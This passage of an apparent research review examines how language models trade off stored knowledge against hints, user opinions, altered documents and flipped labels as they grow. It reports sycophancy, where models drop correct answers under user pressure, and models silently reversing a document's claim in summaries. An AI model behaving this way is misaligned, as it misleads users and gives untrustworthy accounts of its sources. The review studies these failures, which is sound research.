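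In two worked examples, the models wrote out their reasoning. In the first, they had to give the value of 1 shifted left by three places in Python, which is 8, and the hint pointed to 3. Llama 8B miscalculated the result as 4 but still chose the hinted answer. Llama 70B began by correcting the hint. In the second, the hint contained a plausible but false argument about a sorting algorithm's running time, and again only the smaller model adopted it.

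### Words that gain from being mentioned

Merely mentioning a word makes a language model more likely to output it. Kukreja and colleagues call this contextual entrainment and measure it with the logit shift, which is how much the context changes the word's logit. They put one of four kinds of text before factual questions covering 47 kinds of relation. For "The capital of Germany is", the text might be a false claim ("The capital of Germany is Munich"), a related truth ("The Eiffel Tower is in Paris"), an irrelevant truth ("The water is warm") or a random word ("Calculator"). They then measured the shift for the wrong answer that each text introduced: "Munich", "Paris", "warm" or "Calculator".

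They then fitted the curve

E(N) = a · N^b

where E is the shift, N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope b. A negative b means that the shift shrinks as models grow. The models were seven sizes of Cerebras-GPT and six of Pythia, all of them base models.

| Text before the question | b, Cerebras-GPT | Shift, 111 million → 13 billion | b, Pythia | Shift, 410 million → 12 billion |
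|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | −0.33 | 9.69 → 2.30 | −0.26 | 4.85 → 2.06 |
| Related truth | −0.13 | 7.06 → 3.90 | −0.09 | 4.78 → 3.69 |
| Irrelevant truth | +0.09 | 3.02 → 4.61 | +0.08 | 2.09 → 2.72 |
| Random word | +0.22 | 0.82 → 1.97 | +0.16 | 1.68 → 2.78 |

In both the Cerebras-GPT and Pythia families, larger models respond less to false claims and related facts, and more to irrelevant sentences and stray words. This holds even though larger Cerebras-GPT models were also trained on more text and larger Pythia models were not.

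The largest Cerebras-GPT model has about 117 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the fit predicts that the shift for false claims will fall by a factor of 117^0.33, or about 4.8. The measured shift fell from 9.69 to 2.30, a factor of 4.2. The fit is worse at the upper end. Between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, it predicts a fall by a factor of about 1.7, but the measured shift only fell from 2.46 to 2.30, so extending the curve to much larger models would be risky.

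The shift is also positive at every size. In the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, the false claim still adds 2.30 to Munich's logit. Berlin's logit shares part of that increase, however, because a sentence about a capital raises the logits of cities in general. The output depends on Berlin's lead over Munich, so the next table gives the average lead of the true answer in Cerebras-GPT and the amount by which the false claim reduces it, both in nats.

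| Cerebras-GPT model | Lead without the claim | Push from the claim | Lead with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 million | 0.97 | 6.50 | −5.53 |
| 256 million | 1.19 | 4.57 | −3.38 |
| 590 million | 0.98 | 3.32 | −2.35 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.83 | 1.11 | −0.27 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.72 | 1.67 | −0.95 |
| 6.7 billion | 1.12 | 1.23 | −0.11 |
| 13 billion | 2.10 | 1.07 | 1.03 |

Only the largest model still favours the true answer, on average, after reading the false claim. Up to 6.7 billion parameters, the growing resistance does not come from a stronger prior, because the lead without the claim hardly changes. It comes from a weaker push, and nearly all of that weakening happens below 1.3 billion parameters. (The same calculation isn't possible for Pythia, because the paper's separate shifts for the two answers don't match the differences it reports.)

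The smallest models probably shift so far toward the false answer because they copy it blindly. The false claim repeats the exact wording of the question and follows it with "Munich", so a model that only continues repeated phrases will output "Munich" again. A random word doesn't follow the question's wording, which may be why it shifts the smallest model less than a tenth as much. Fouilhé and colleagues saw similar copying in small Pythia models.

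Kukreja and colleagues describe the largest models as twice as prone to copying arbitrary words. This is true of how far a random word shifts the models' predictions, but it is misleading about their output, because the word starts much further behind the true answer in the larger model. After the random word, the true answer still led it by an average of 5.54 nats in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model and 8.24 in the largest. With those leads, Berlin would be about 250 times as probable as "Calculator" in the smallest model and about 3,800 times as probable in the largest.

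### Users' opinions

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give the answer a user favours, whether or not it is right. The best-known claim that it gets worse with model size comes from Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Each prompt contained a user's short biography and stated views, followed by a multiple-choice question on politics, philosophy or language research. In a series of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, the larger models chose the user's side more often.

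The finding was replicated in one other model family but not in another. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) ran the same three sets of questions on PaLM. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. It also rose with size in the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM models. But *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) cites a rerun of the language-research questions in which OpenAI's base models showed little or no sycophancy at any size.

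These questions have no right answer, which limits what they can reveal about priors. When Wei, Huang and colleagues removed the user's views, the models showed no built-in preference for the options that the user would have favoured. On average, then, there was almost no prior to overcome, and the questions measure only how much the user's views influence the answer. That influence depends partly on skill, because the model has to work out which lettered option fits the user's biography. Wei, Huang and colleagues suggest that larger models may do this better. A small model that picks options at random will appear to resist the user's views.

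They also tested claims that are plainly false. A user introduced as a mathematics professor agreed that 1 + 1 = 956446, and the model had to say whether it agreed too. Every Flan-PaLM model except the smallest rejected such sums almost every time when the prompt left out the user's opinion, but models of all sizes tended to switch to agreeing when it was included. Knowing the right answer did not protect the larger models here. A short round of further training, on examples in which the truth of a claim did not depend on the user's view, brought the larger models back to nearly perfect accuracy, but the smallest began to agree with every false sum.

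### Factual questions in 2026

Later work has mostly used questions with right answers, and on these larger models are usually harder to mislead. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 instruction-tuned models 42,608 factual questions, with and without a user's opinion. Every model was swayed to some extent, but larger models gave up right answers less often when the user suggested a wrong one. The improvement was steepest between 1 and 10 billion parameters and levelled off after that.

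When a model got a question wrong and the user suggested the right answer, larger models in most families accepted the correction more often. This supports the conclusion from the hint experiments, because a model that ignored its users would reject good and bad suggestions alike. However, a larger model may have partly learned the right answer already, which would make it more likely to accept the correction. When the user suggested a different wrong answer, larger models were no better at abandoning their own mistakes.

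Model size only loosely predicts how much social cues in the prompt change a model's answers. *SyPS* (2026), which measures this effect, reports that its largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive, but models between 7 and 14 billion parameters differed widely.

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured the true answer's lead in a neutral prompt separately from sensitivity to pressure in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They kept only questions on which a model preferred the truth in a neutral prompt and had also produced the right answer at least once in 20 free attempts, then applied 13 kinds of pressure. In base models, the true answer's lead grew with size, but the models also became slightly more sensitive to pressure. In instruction-tuned models, the lead grew faster and sensitivity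 fell. Small tuned models could be easier to sway than their base versions, while large ones were usually harder.

Yao and colleagues tested larger models, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 72 billion. They placed a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before each question. This moved the Llama models by 2 to 4 nats at both sizes and the Qwen2.5 base models by 1.4 to 2.8 nats, with no decline as size increased. The lead of the base models' own answers stayed between 2 and 5 nats, so size added little to that lead.

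Kukreja and colleagues' results look different because the push they measured fell by about five-sixths, but most of that fall was in models smaller than any that Yao and colleagues tested. Perhaps very small models copy repeated phrases, this copying fades by about a billion parameters, and a claim in the prompt then has roughly the same effect as base models get larger. That would fit all three studies, but their prompts differ too much to be sure.

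Some apparent deference to the user is ordinary entrainment, a model's tendency to favor words that appear in its prompt. Yao and colleagues included a sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it ("One of the listed options is B"). In the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this sentence shifted answers at least half as much as a professor's statement did. An experiment without such a control will overstate how much a model defers to people.

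Larger models seem to distinguish better between sources. In the Qwen2.5 base models, the user's opinion counted for 0.5 nats more than a professor's at the smallest size and 0.5 nats less at the largest. The tuned 7-billion-parameter version barely discounted the opinion of a stranger described as almost always wrong, while the tuned versions from 14 to 72 billion discounted it by about 4 nats when tested in chat format. A single rate of agreement would hide these sensible changes.

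A user's claims about their own expertise matter much less. Seo and colleagues found little difference between users who called themselves experts and users who said they weren't. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average when the user stated a plain opinion, and the expertise the user claimed changed that rate by less than five points in any model. In De Marez and colleagues' tests, models gave up 55% of their right answers when an expert endorsed a wrong one, but a user who claimed to be a professor and endorsed no answer had almost no effect.

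### Resisting a sentence but yielding to a user

Whether a model gives way depends on how strongly it favours its own answer as well as on who is speaking. Even a weak push from the user can decide its answer to a political question, on which it may have no firm view, but the same push may not be enough to overturn a well-known fact. Yao and colleagues found that, within a model, the push of a user's opinion varied by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers, while the strength of the model's preference for its own answer varied several-fold. Most of the answers that changed were therefore ones the model had held loosely. A larger model can thus become more sycophantic on opinions and less so on facts.

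A strong prior protects an answer much less when the hint comes after the model has answered. Yao and colleagues put the sentence "I think the answer is X" either before the question or in a reply to the model's right answer. In the tuned models, it overturned 12% to 52% of right answers when it came before the question and 61% to 100% when it came as a reply. The tuned OLMo-2 models changed all of their most firmly held answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the exception and changed only about a quarter of its most firmly held answers.

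Tuning seems to be the main source of this habit. When the user objected ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right"), base models mostly kept their answers, while every tuned model gave up more of its answers than its base version did. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) offer a likely reason in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Human raters, whose judgments are used to train assistants, were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, and they sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. A model trained on such ratings can learn to change its answer when a user objects, however well it has learned the facts.

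Yao and colleagues report their size comparison only for opinions placed before the question. For longer conversations, they cite a study of 17 models by Hong and colleagues (2025), in which larger models resisted repeated pressure better and tuning made models more sycophantic. But scale has not removed the problem. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang (2026) found that leading models that had correctly rejected a flawed causal claim often changed their answer when a user challenged it.

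Training can also change sycophancy quickly within a single product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that users found too flattering, and withdrew it within days. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company attributed the flattery to overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

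## Documents and tables that contradict what the model knows

In retrieval-augmented answering, a search system finds documents related to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. The model answers from those documents, which may be newer than its training text or private to the user. A company's database may also hold figures for a hypothetical scenario, and a model that replaces them with figures from its training text has made a mistake, even if those figures are accurate.

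In many of these tests, researchers give a model a document or table that matches the real world, then an altered version, and measure how much its accuracy drops. The prompt usually makes its purpose clearer than a single false sentence does. But accuracy can drop for reasons other than a strong prior.

### Unfamiliar rules and altered documents

In an early example of the paired design, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed rules rather than facts. For *Reasoning or Reciting?*, they gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 ordinary and altered versions of 11 tasks. For instance, the models added numbers in base 9 as well as base 10, and judged chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. To check that a model understood the altered rule, the researchers also gave it a much easier problem, such as naming the next number in base 9.

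Most models beat chance under the altered rules but did much worse than under the ordinary ones. This was often true even when they passed the easy check. In arithmetic, some scores fell from near-perfect to near zero. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Lack of practice probably explains part of this. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. Unlike a question about a redefined π, a sum in base 9 takes a skill that the model may never have learned properly, so it can fail even if it has no bias towards the base-10 answer.

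In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou tested models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a source document. They altered the answer in the document by varying amounts, so a dose, for example, might be anything from a tenth of the true figure to ten times it. Some documents were correct, and a good model would use those to correct its own mistakes and reject the rest.

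| Model | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was right | Followed a right document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

If we leave out the 26% of Llama 3's answers that matched neither the wrong document nor its earlier answer, it followed the document 72% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-4o and 35% for Claude Opus. Llama 3 seems to resist wrong documents better than GPT-4o only when those answers are included.

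Models followed a document less often when its figure was far from their own answer, and when they had given that answer a high probability. Depending on the topic, each rise of 10 percentage points in that probability lowered the rate of following the document by 1 to 4.5 percentage points. So a stronger prior makes a given model harder to steer away from it, though the effect is fairly mild.

The table compares named commercial models, so it does not test the effect of size, even though Claude Opus resisted wrong documents more than Claude Sonnet. Developers mostly keep parameter counts secret, and names like "Opus" or "Mini" show a model's place in a product range rather than its number of parameters. The models also differ in training text, tuning and how they interpret a user's request. Any of these differences could explain why GPT-4o followed wrong documents twice as often as Claude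 Opus.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-4 did best on an ordinary test of compass directions but lost the most accuracy when the directions changed, while PaLM-2 started lower and lost the least. They compared this with inverse scaling but said they had no information about the models' sizes.

### Altered databases

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, copied a real database of football players, clubs, countries and transfers, keeping its structure but adding false values. The copy gives countries the wrong capitals, places clubs in the wrong countries and changes players' birth dates. The researchers prepared 214 questions, each with one version for the real database and one for the altered copy. Every prompt contained the rows needed for the answer, mixed with irrelevant ones, and an instruction to use only the tables.

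The questions have three levels. At level 1, the model reads a value from one row of one table. At level 2, it follows a link between tables, for instance from a player to the country of the player's club. At level 3, it takes several steps, such as finding a player's last transfer before a given date and then comparing two clubs. The table shows accuracy on the real database, then on the altered one.

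| Model | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) | Level 3 (%) | All questions (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98 → 100 | 95 → 89 | 95 → 89 | 95.8 → 92.1 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100 → 100 | 95 → 85 | 77 → 58 | 90.2 → 79.9 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98 → 97 | 90 → 70 | 66 → 55 | 84.1 → 72.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 97 → 98 | 92 → 72 | 59 → 45 | 82.2 → 70.1 | 12.1 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 92 → 87 | 75 → 43 | 46 → 34 | 69.6 → 52.3 | 17.3 |
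| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 89 → 69 | 78 → 35 | 41 → 31 | 68.2 → 43.5 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 80 → 66 | 63 → 34 | 43 → 35 | 61.2 → 43.5 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 74 → 57 | 30 → 16 | 30 → 28 | 42.5 → 32.2 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 46 → 34 | 10 → 8 | 28 → 23 | 26.6 → 20.6 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 18 → 2 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 5.1 → 0.9 | 4.2 |

The strongest models could read a false value from a single table almost perfectly, but they lost accuracy when they had to combine tables. Wang and Liu conclude that the gap grows as the reasoning gets harder, but among the more capable models this holds at every step only for GPT-5.4-Mini. The others lost more at level 2 than at level 3. One possible reason is that many level 3 questions depend on the transfer records, which the researchers left unchanged.

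Among models that score above 60% on the real database, the gap mostly narrows as accuracy rises, from about 18 to 25 points for the weakest to under 4 for Gemini. It narrows again below 60%, but because those models have less accuracy to lose. Llama-3.2-1B answers only 10% of the level 2 questions correctly on the real database, so it can't lose more than 10 points however strongly its prior interferes. Its overall gap of 6 points is close to Gemini's, but Gemini uses the false values successfully, whereas Llama-3.2-1B can hardly use the tables at all.

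Dividing the gap by the original accuracy partly corrects for this. By that measure, the Qwen3.5 and Gemma models get better at following the tables as they grow, while the tuned Llama models get worse. Qwen3.5 loses 29% of its accuracy at 2 billion parameters and 14% at 9 billion, and the smaller Gemma model loses 25% while the larger loses 15%. The tuned Llama models lose 23%, 24% and 36% at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

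Llama's decline might come from larger models having memorized more about football, rather than from a growing refusal to accept the table. Better memory can make up for more reading failures on the real database, but not on the altered one. In an invented example, a model reads the right value for 60% of the questions and otherwise answers from memory, which is correct half the time. It would score 80% on the real database and 60% on the altered one, a gap of 20 points, without ever rejecting a value it had read. Wang and Liu found explanations in which models relied on real-world knowledge instead of the table, but such explanations fit either account. They plan to ask the same questions without any tables, which would show how much each model could answer from memory.

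### How much knowledge the task needs

*Task Matters* varies the task while keeping the conflict fixed. To establish what each model believed, the researchers asked it about both candidate answers in several wordings and kept only the questions it answered consistently. They then wrote passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. If a model believes that boulders made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity made them, and an absurd one is that a dance party did.

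Contradictions between the passage and the model's knowledge made little difference in the simplest task, which was to copy out the sentence that answered the question. They lowered accuracy a good deal when the model had to answer a multiple-choice question using only the passage, and when it had to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge. The table shows accuracy for the two model families with more than one size.

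| Accuracy (%) | Passage only: agrees | Passage only: plausible contradiction | Passage only: absurd contradiction | Own knowledge only: agrees | Own knowledge only: plausible contradiction | Own knowledge only: absurd contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8 | 48.9 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 11.9 | 31.2 |
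| OLMo2-13B | 25.9 | 16.0 | 4.8 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 50.4 |

Plausible passages influenced the larger Qwen model more than the smaller one, whether the models were told to follow the passages or ignore them. The larger model did better when told to follow such a passage (70% against 47%) and worse when told to ignore it (26% against 49%). A single measure of steerability would miss that the larger model was easier to steer with a document but harder to steer with an instruction to disregard one.

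Contradicting passages influenced the model's answers more when they gave reasons why their answer was right. With these passages, Qwen2.5-14B scored 85.5% on the passage-only task, almost as high as with passages that matched its knowledge, and its score on the own-knowledge task fell to 4.1%.

The OLMo models show the opposite pattern, but OLMo2-13B scored only 26% on the passage-only task even when the passage matched its beliefs. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so its losses on that task are weak evidence. The researchers also built each test from one model's own beliefs, so no two models answered the same set of questions, which further weakens the comparison between sizes. The two Qwen models had 6,217 and 4,250 questions, and the OLMo models had only 177 and 456.

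Contradictory passages also lowered the scores of GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study. On the own-knowledge task, it scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with what it knew, 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible and 71.8% when it was absurd. On the passage-only task, it lost about 31 points when the contradiction was absurd. The paper describes this as the largest such loss, but its results show a loss of about 46 points for Qwen2.5-14B.

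Some questions require both the passage and the model's own knowledge. If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside what it knows about Paris but keep what it knows about the tower. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tested this ability with yes/no questions about causes, where guessing scores 50%. The table covers GPT-4o, with and without written-out reasoning, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode.

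| What the prompt told the model to assume | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Something it already knew | Heavy rain causes flooding; does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| A new link | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables; does it improve his health? | 60–75% |
| A contradiction | Heavy rain makes deserts expand; does it help cacti grow? | Close to 50% |
| Something irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks; does heavy rain cause flooding? | High, with GPT-5 nearly perfect |

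Further training on 160 examples raised GPT-4o's score on new links to about 90% but barely helped with contradictions. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern, so these results don't suggest that a more capable model handles contradictions better.

Some of these questions are unclear, though. Assuming that rain makes deserts expand doesn't settle whether rain still waters plants, so a careful reader might answer yes or no about the cacti. The prompt for direct answers also encouraged the models to extrapolate beyond what it stated. A reasoning model may score close to chance on such short problems because it is unclear what to assume, rather than because the model can't set its knowledge aside.

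Yamin and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on artificial facts. After further training, these networks made the opposite error, using the assumption in the prompt even when it was irrelevant. Networks that saw such assumptions throughout their original training scored nearly 100%, so the difficulty isn't built into the networks' design. The researchers suggest that commercial models rely on stored facts partly because developers tune them to be factual.

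### Can the set-up explain the contradictory findings?

Some experiments find that models cling to stored answers, and others find that they readily accept what a document contains. Jeripity Venkata argues that the two groups studied different situations, and that a different variable decides the outcome in each:

- When the prompt contains one document and a question, the quality of the document matters most.
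- When the model has already committed itself to an answer, the strength of its prior matters most.
- When the instructions name the source to trust, the instructions matter most.

The large effect of instructions in the same study, described earlier, is good evidence for the last of these claims. The claim about commitment rests on that study's conversations in which a new source contradicted the model's first answer. The table shows how often the model switched to the source's false answer, for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get few, moderate or many views.

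| Model | Few views | Moderate | Many views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 88.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 86.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 52.0% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 78.7% | 53.8% |

Llama's rate falls the most, from 0.846 to 0.538. Jeripity Venkata uses page views as a stand-in for certainty, reasonably assuming that models have read more about popular subjects. But page views also predict whether the model knows the answer. If a model only guessed the director of an obscure film, a correction doesn't conflict with anything it knows. In a related test, Llama abandoned its first answer on 83% of the questions it had answered wrongly and 57% of those it had answered correctly. Some of the fall in Llama's rate therefore probably reflects missing knowledge, which the analysis does not control for.

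Llama and Gemini also fit the scheme poorly. Llama followed false sentences less often for popular subjects even when it hadn't committed to an answer, and Gemini almost always followed them even after it had.

The scheme partly explains earlier disagreements. It attributes the stubbornness that Longpre and colleagues found to their method of swapping a single name, which can leave the rest of a passage at odds with the new answer. Xie and colleagues instead used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models accepted about 96% of them. However, Jeripity Venkata did not test this explanation by varying the quality of the document. The explanation also leaves out the training of Longpre and colleagues' models, which had taught them to ignore passages.

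*Task Matters* explains a different disagreement, over whether contradictions do harm. They seem harmless in studies where the model only has to copy and damaging in studies where it has to use what it knows, so a result from one kind of task shouldn't be expected to hold for the other.

Neither explanation resolves the disagreement about size. Experiments with altered passages by Zhou and colleagues and by Li and colleagues found opposite effects of size, although they fall into the same category in both schemes. *Task Matters* has only two pairs of models from the same family, and Jeripity Venkata compared five models from five companies.

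The idea of three situations can still be tested. If the strength of a model's prior matters mainly after it has given an answer, larger models should be harder to correct mid-conversation, but not much harder to steer with a good document at the start. Comparing several sizes of one model family in both situations would test this.

### Summaries of documents that the model disagrees with

Summarising is a useful test because a summary should report what the document claims, whether or not the claim is true. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) tested models on 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair describe the same large study in the same words, except for the conclusion, which matches the model's prior in one version and contradicts it in the other. Models had to summarise each document in one sentence.

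The researchers counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate note of disagreement. They subtracted the faithful share for rejected claims from the faithful share for accepted ones. The table gives this gap for the model families with two sizes. Tulu 3 is a set of openly documented models. Preference tuning is further training on pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better.

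| Models | Gap in the smaller model (points) | Gap in the larger model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) | 7.2 | 26.1 |
| OLMo 3 after preference tuning (7 and 32 billion) | 11.3 | 24.7 |
| Tulu 3 after training on example answers only (8 and 70 billion) | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Tulu 3 after preference tuning (8 and 70 billion) | 26.1 | 31.2 |
| Tulu 3, final versions (8 and 70 billion) | 23.2 | 31.4 |

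In every family tested, the gap was wider in the larger of the two finished models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap, at 32.3 points. This is some of the clearest evidence that larger models can be worse at working from a document. But before preference tuning, the larger Tulu 3 model had a slightly smaller gap than the smaller one, so size alone does not produce the effect, as Zahraei and colleagues note.

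The gap also depends on the document's subject. When the open models answered a question about the document instead of summarising it, the gap averaged 30.6 points for health misinformation, social bias and similar topics, and 9.5 points for ordinary facts and mathematics. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from training models not to spread harmful claims, rather than from their knowledge that a claim is false.

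The gap also combines very different failures. On the sensitive topics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarise 46.6% of the rejected documents and reversed the claim in only 1.3%. After preference tuning, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model reversed the claim in 46.9%, with no sign that it had done so. A reader can see a refusal and look elsewhere, but a reversed summary misinforms them about the document.

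Instructing models to report only what the document states raised the share of faithful answers by about 17 points for both Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, so part of their unfaithfulness came from how they understood the task. But 5 of the 15 models tested did worse with the instruction, partly because it also forbade the separate notes in which some models had disagreed with a claim while still reporting it. Writing out its reasoning widened Llama 3.1 70B's gap from 26 to 41 points, although the same technique had helped PaLM change familiar proverbs.

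*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, September 2026) found that disbelief had almost no effect on how faithfully models reported their input. The researchers gave nine open models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and told them to write the facts up as sentences. Some lists were true, some had names and dates swapped, and some used invented names and dates. A language model, Kimi K3, scored each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to its list.

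| Models | True facts | Altered facts |
|---|---|---|
| Under about 4 billion parameters | 3.80 | 3.73 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.73 |
| Over 100 billion parameters | 4.94 | 4.92 |

Larger models followed the lists more faithfully, and their faithfulness fell less when the facts were false, though their scores were so close to the maximum that a difference could hardly show. They were also better at recognising which lists were false, so they did not follow them merely because they missed the errors.

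The size of the loss depended on the judge. When Kimi K3 was the judge, altered facts lowered scores by 0.05 points on average. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which agreed less well with human ratings, the same texts appeared to lose 0.18 points. Judges are language models with their own priors, and they may mark down a text for repeating something false. In an example from *Task Matters*, GPT-4o rejected an answer that matched the passage because the answer also repeated the passage's advice to treat toothache with sandpaper and motor oil. Wang and Liu also used GPT-4o to mark their football questions. They corrected its instructions after checking samples by hand, but any remaining bias of this kind would make their gaps look wider than they are.

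The two 2026 studies of writing from documents differ in how strongly the models' priors conflicted with the material. Zahraei and colleagues used claims that models reject firmly, many of them harmful. Kochelka and colleagues used local facts that even their best model sorted correctly into true, altered and invented only 54% of the time, where guessing would score 33%, so the data had only weak priors to overcome. One error they describe involves a much better-known fact. The data dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year.

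## The competition inside the network and theories of it

Accuracy under flipped labels shows whether the examples influenced the model more than its prior did, but not how strong either influence was. In November 2026, Gao and Gao measured both influences in four sizes of one model family and traced much of the examples' influence to particular parts of the network. The larger models had stronger priors but were still easier to steer away from them.

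### Attention heads and ablation

A transformer processes text in layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer adds to these numbers. After the last layer, the final token's activations determine the logits for the next token.

Layers contain attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens so far and copies mainly from those with the largest shares. MLPs work on each token's numbers separately.

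Researchers use ablation to find out what a head does: they remove it and see how the answer changes. Gao and Gao replaced a head's output with its average over many prompts, which removed anything specific to the current prompt. If the margin for the right label drops by 0.1 nats, the head was contributing about that much. They compared each group of heads with random heads from the same layers, because removing almost anything from a network can do some damage.

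### How a model looks up a label

Gao and Gao began with three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. When a prompt labels pleasant sentences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", about twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence onto the label that follows it. The activations for a "foo" token then carry both the label and the fact that a pleasant sentence came before it. When the model has to label a new sentence, about ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, attend to the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy those labels.

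They tested this by moving activations from one prompt into another. In Qwen3-4B, replacing one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class shifted the margin by 2.87 nats. Moving only the stored classes from the changed prompt into the original, without changing the original's text, shifted the margin by 2.35 nats.

About two dozen other heads work against the readers. These "brakes" lower the logit of whichever label appeared last, which offsets the readers' tendency to favour recent examples. Removing 20 readers from Qwen3-4B lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, and removing 24 brakes raised it by 1.39. Removing random heads changed it by 0.02 and 0.22.

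The readers also depend on a signal that some label has appeared more than once. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class and 96% of the time with six. When no label repeats, the readers put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful.

This switch seems to come from the training text. Gao and Gao trained very small networks from scratch on a similar task. The networks didn't develop the switch when looking up a label always gave the right answer, but they did when the training data also included prompts with unrepeated labels, on which the lookup failed. How readily a model uses its examples may therefore depend on how often examples were reliable in training.

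### Push and pull at four sizes

To compare sizes, Gao and Gao used the Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each prompt had twelve examples in two classes, such as animals and food, or English and Spanish. As described earlier, they used ordinary and flipped versions of every prompt to separate R, the part of the margin that follows the examples, from P, the part that follows the meaning of the words.

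| Nats | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with natural labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin with flipped labels | −0.03 | +0.14 | +0.35 | +1.05 |
| R, push from the examples | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| P, pull of word meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |

In the last column, half the sum of 6.74 and 1.05 is 3.90, and half the difference is 2.85. With flipped labels, the two parts work in opposite directions, leaving 3.90 − 2.85 = 1.05 nats in favour of the examples. Since e^1.05 is about 2.9, the label that fits the examples is nearly three times as probable as the other label. In the smallest model, the two labels are about equally probable.

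Between the smallest and the largest model, the pull of the prior grew 2.6-fold and the push grew 3.6-fold. The 8-billion-parameter model has the strongest prior of the four but is the easiest to steer, because the push grew faster. Wei and colleagues only presumed that the large models in their flipped-label experiment had stronger priors, whereas here the growth of the prior was measured.

P is measured with the twelve examples in the prompt, though, so it is not quite what the model would answer from training alone. Sentences about dogs and soup, labelled "animal" and "food" in either order, make it obvious that the task is about topics, which may strengthen the influence of the words' meanings. A larger model may notice the topic more readily, so some of the growth in P could come from reading the prompt better.

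R has a similar complication, because it is 3.90 nats in the largest model but the margin with arbitrary symbols as labels is only 2.43. Gao and Gao found that many heads help to copy a familiar word but hardly matter for an arbitrary one. However, the push grows with scale even without familiar words. With symbols, where the prior should have almost no effect, the margin rose from 0.32 nats in the smallest model to 2.43 in the largest.

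### The heads behind the trend

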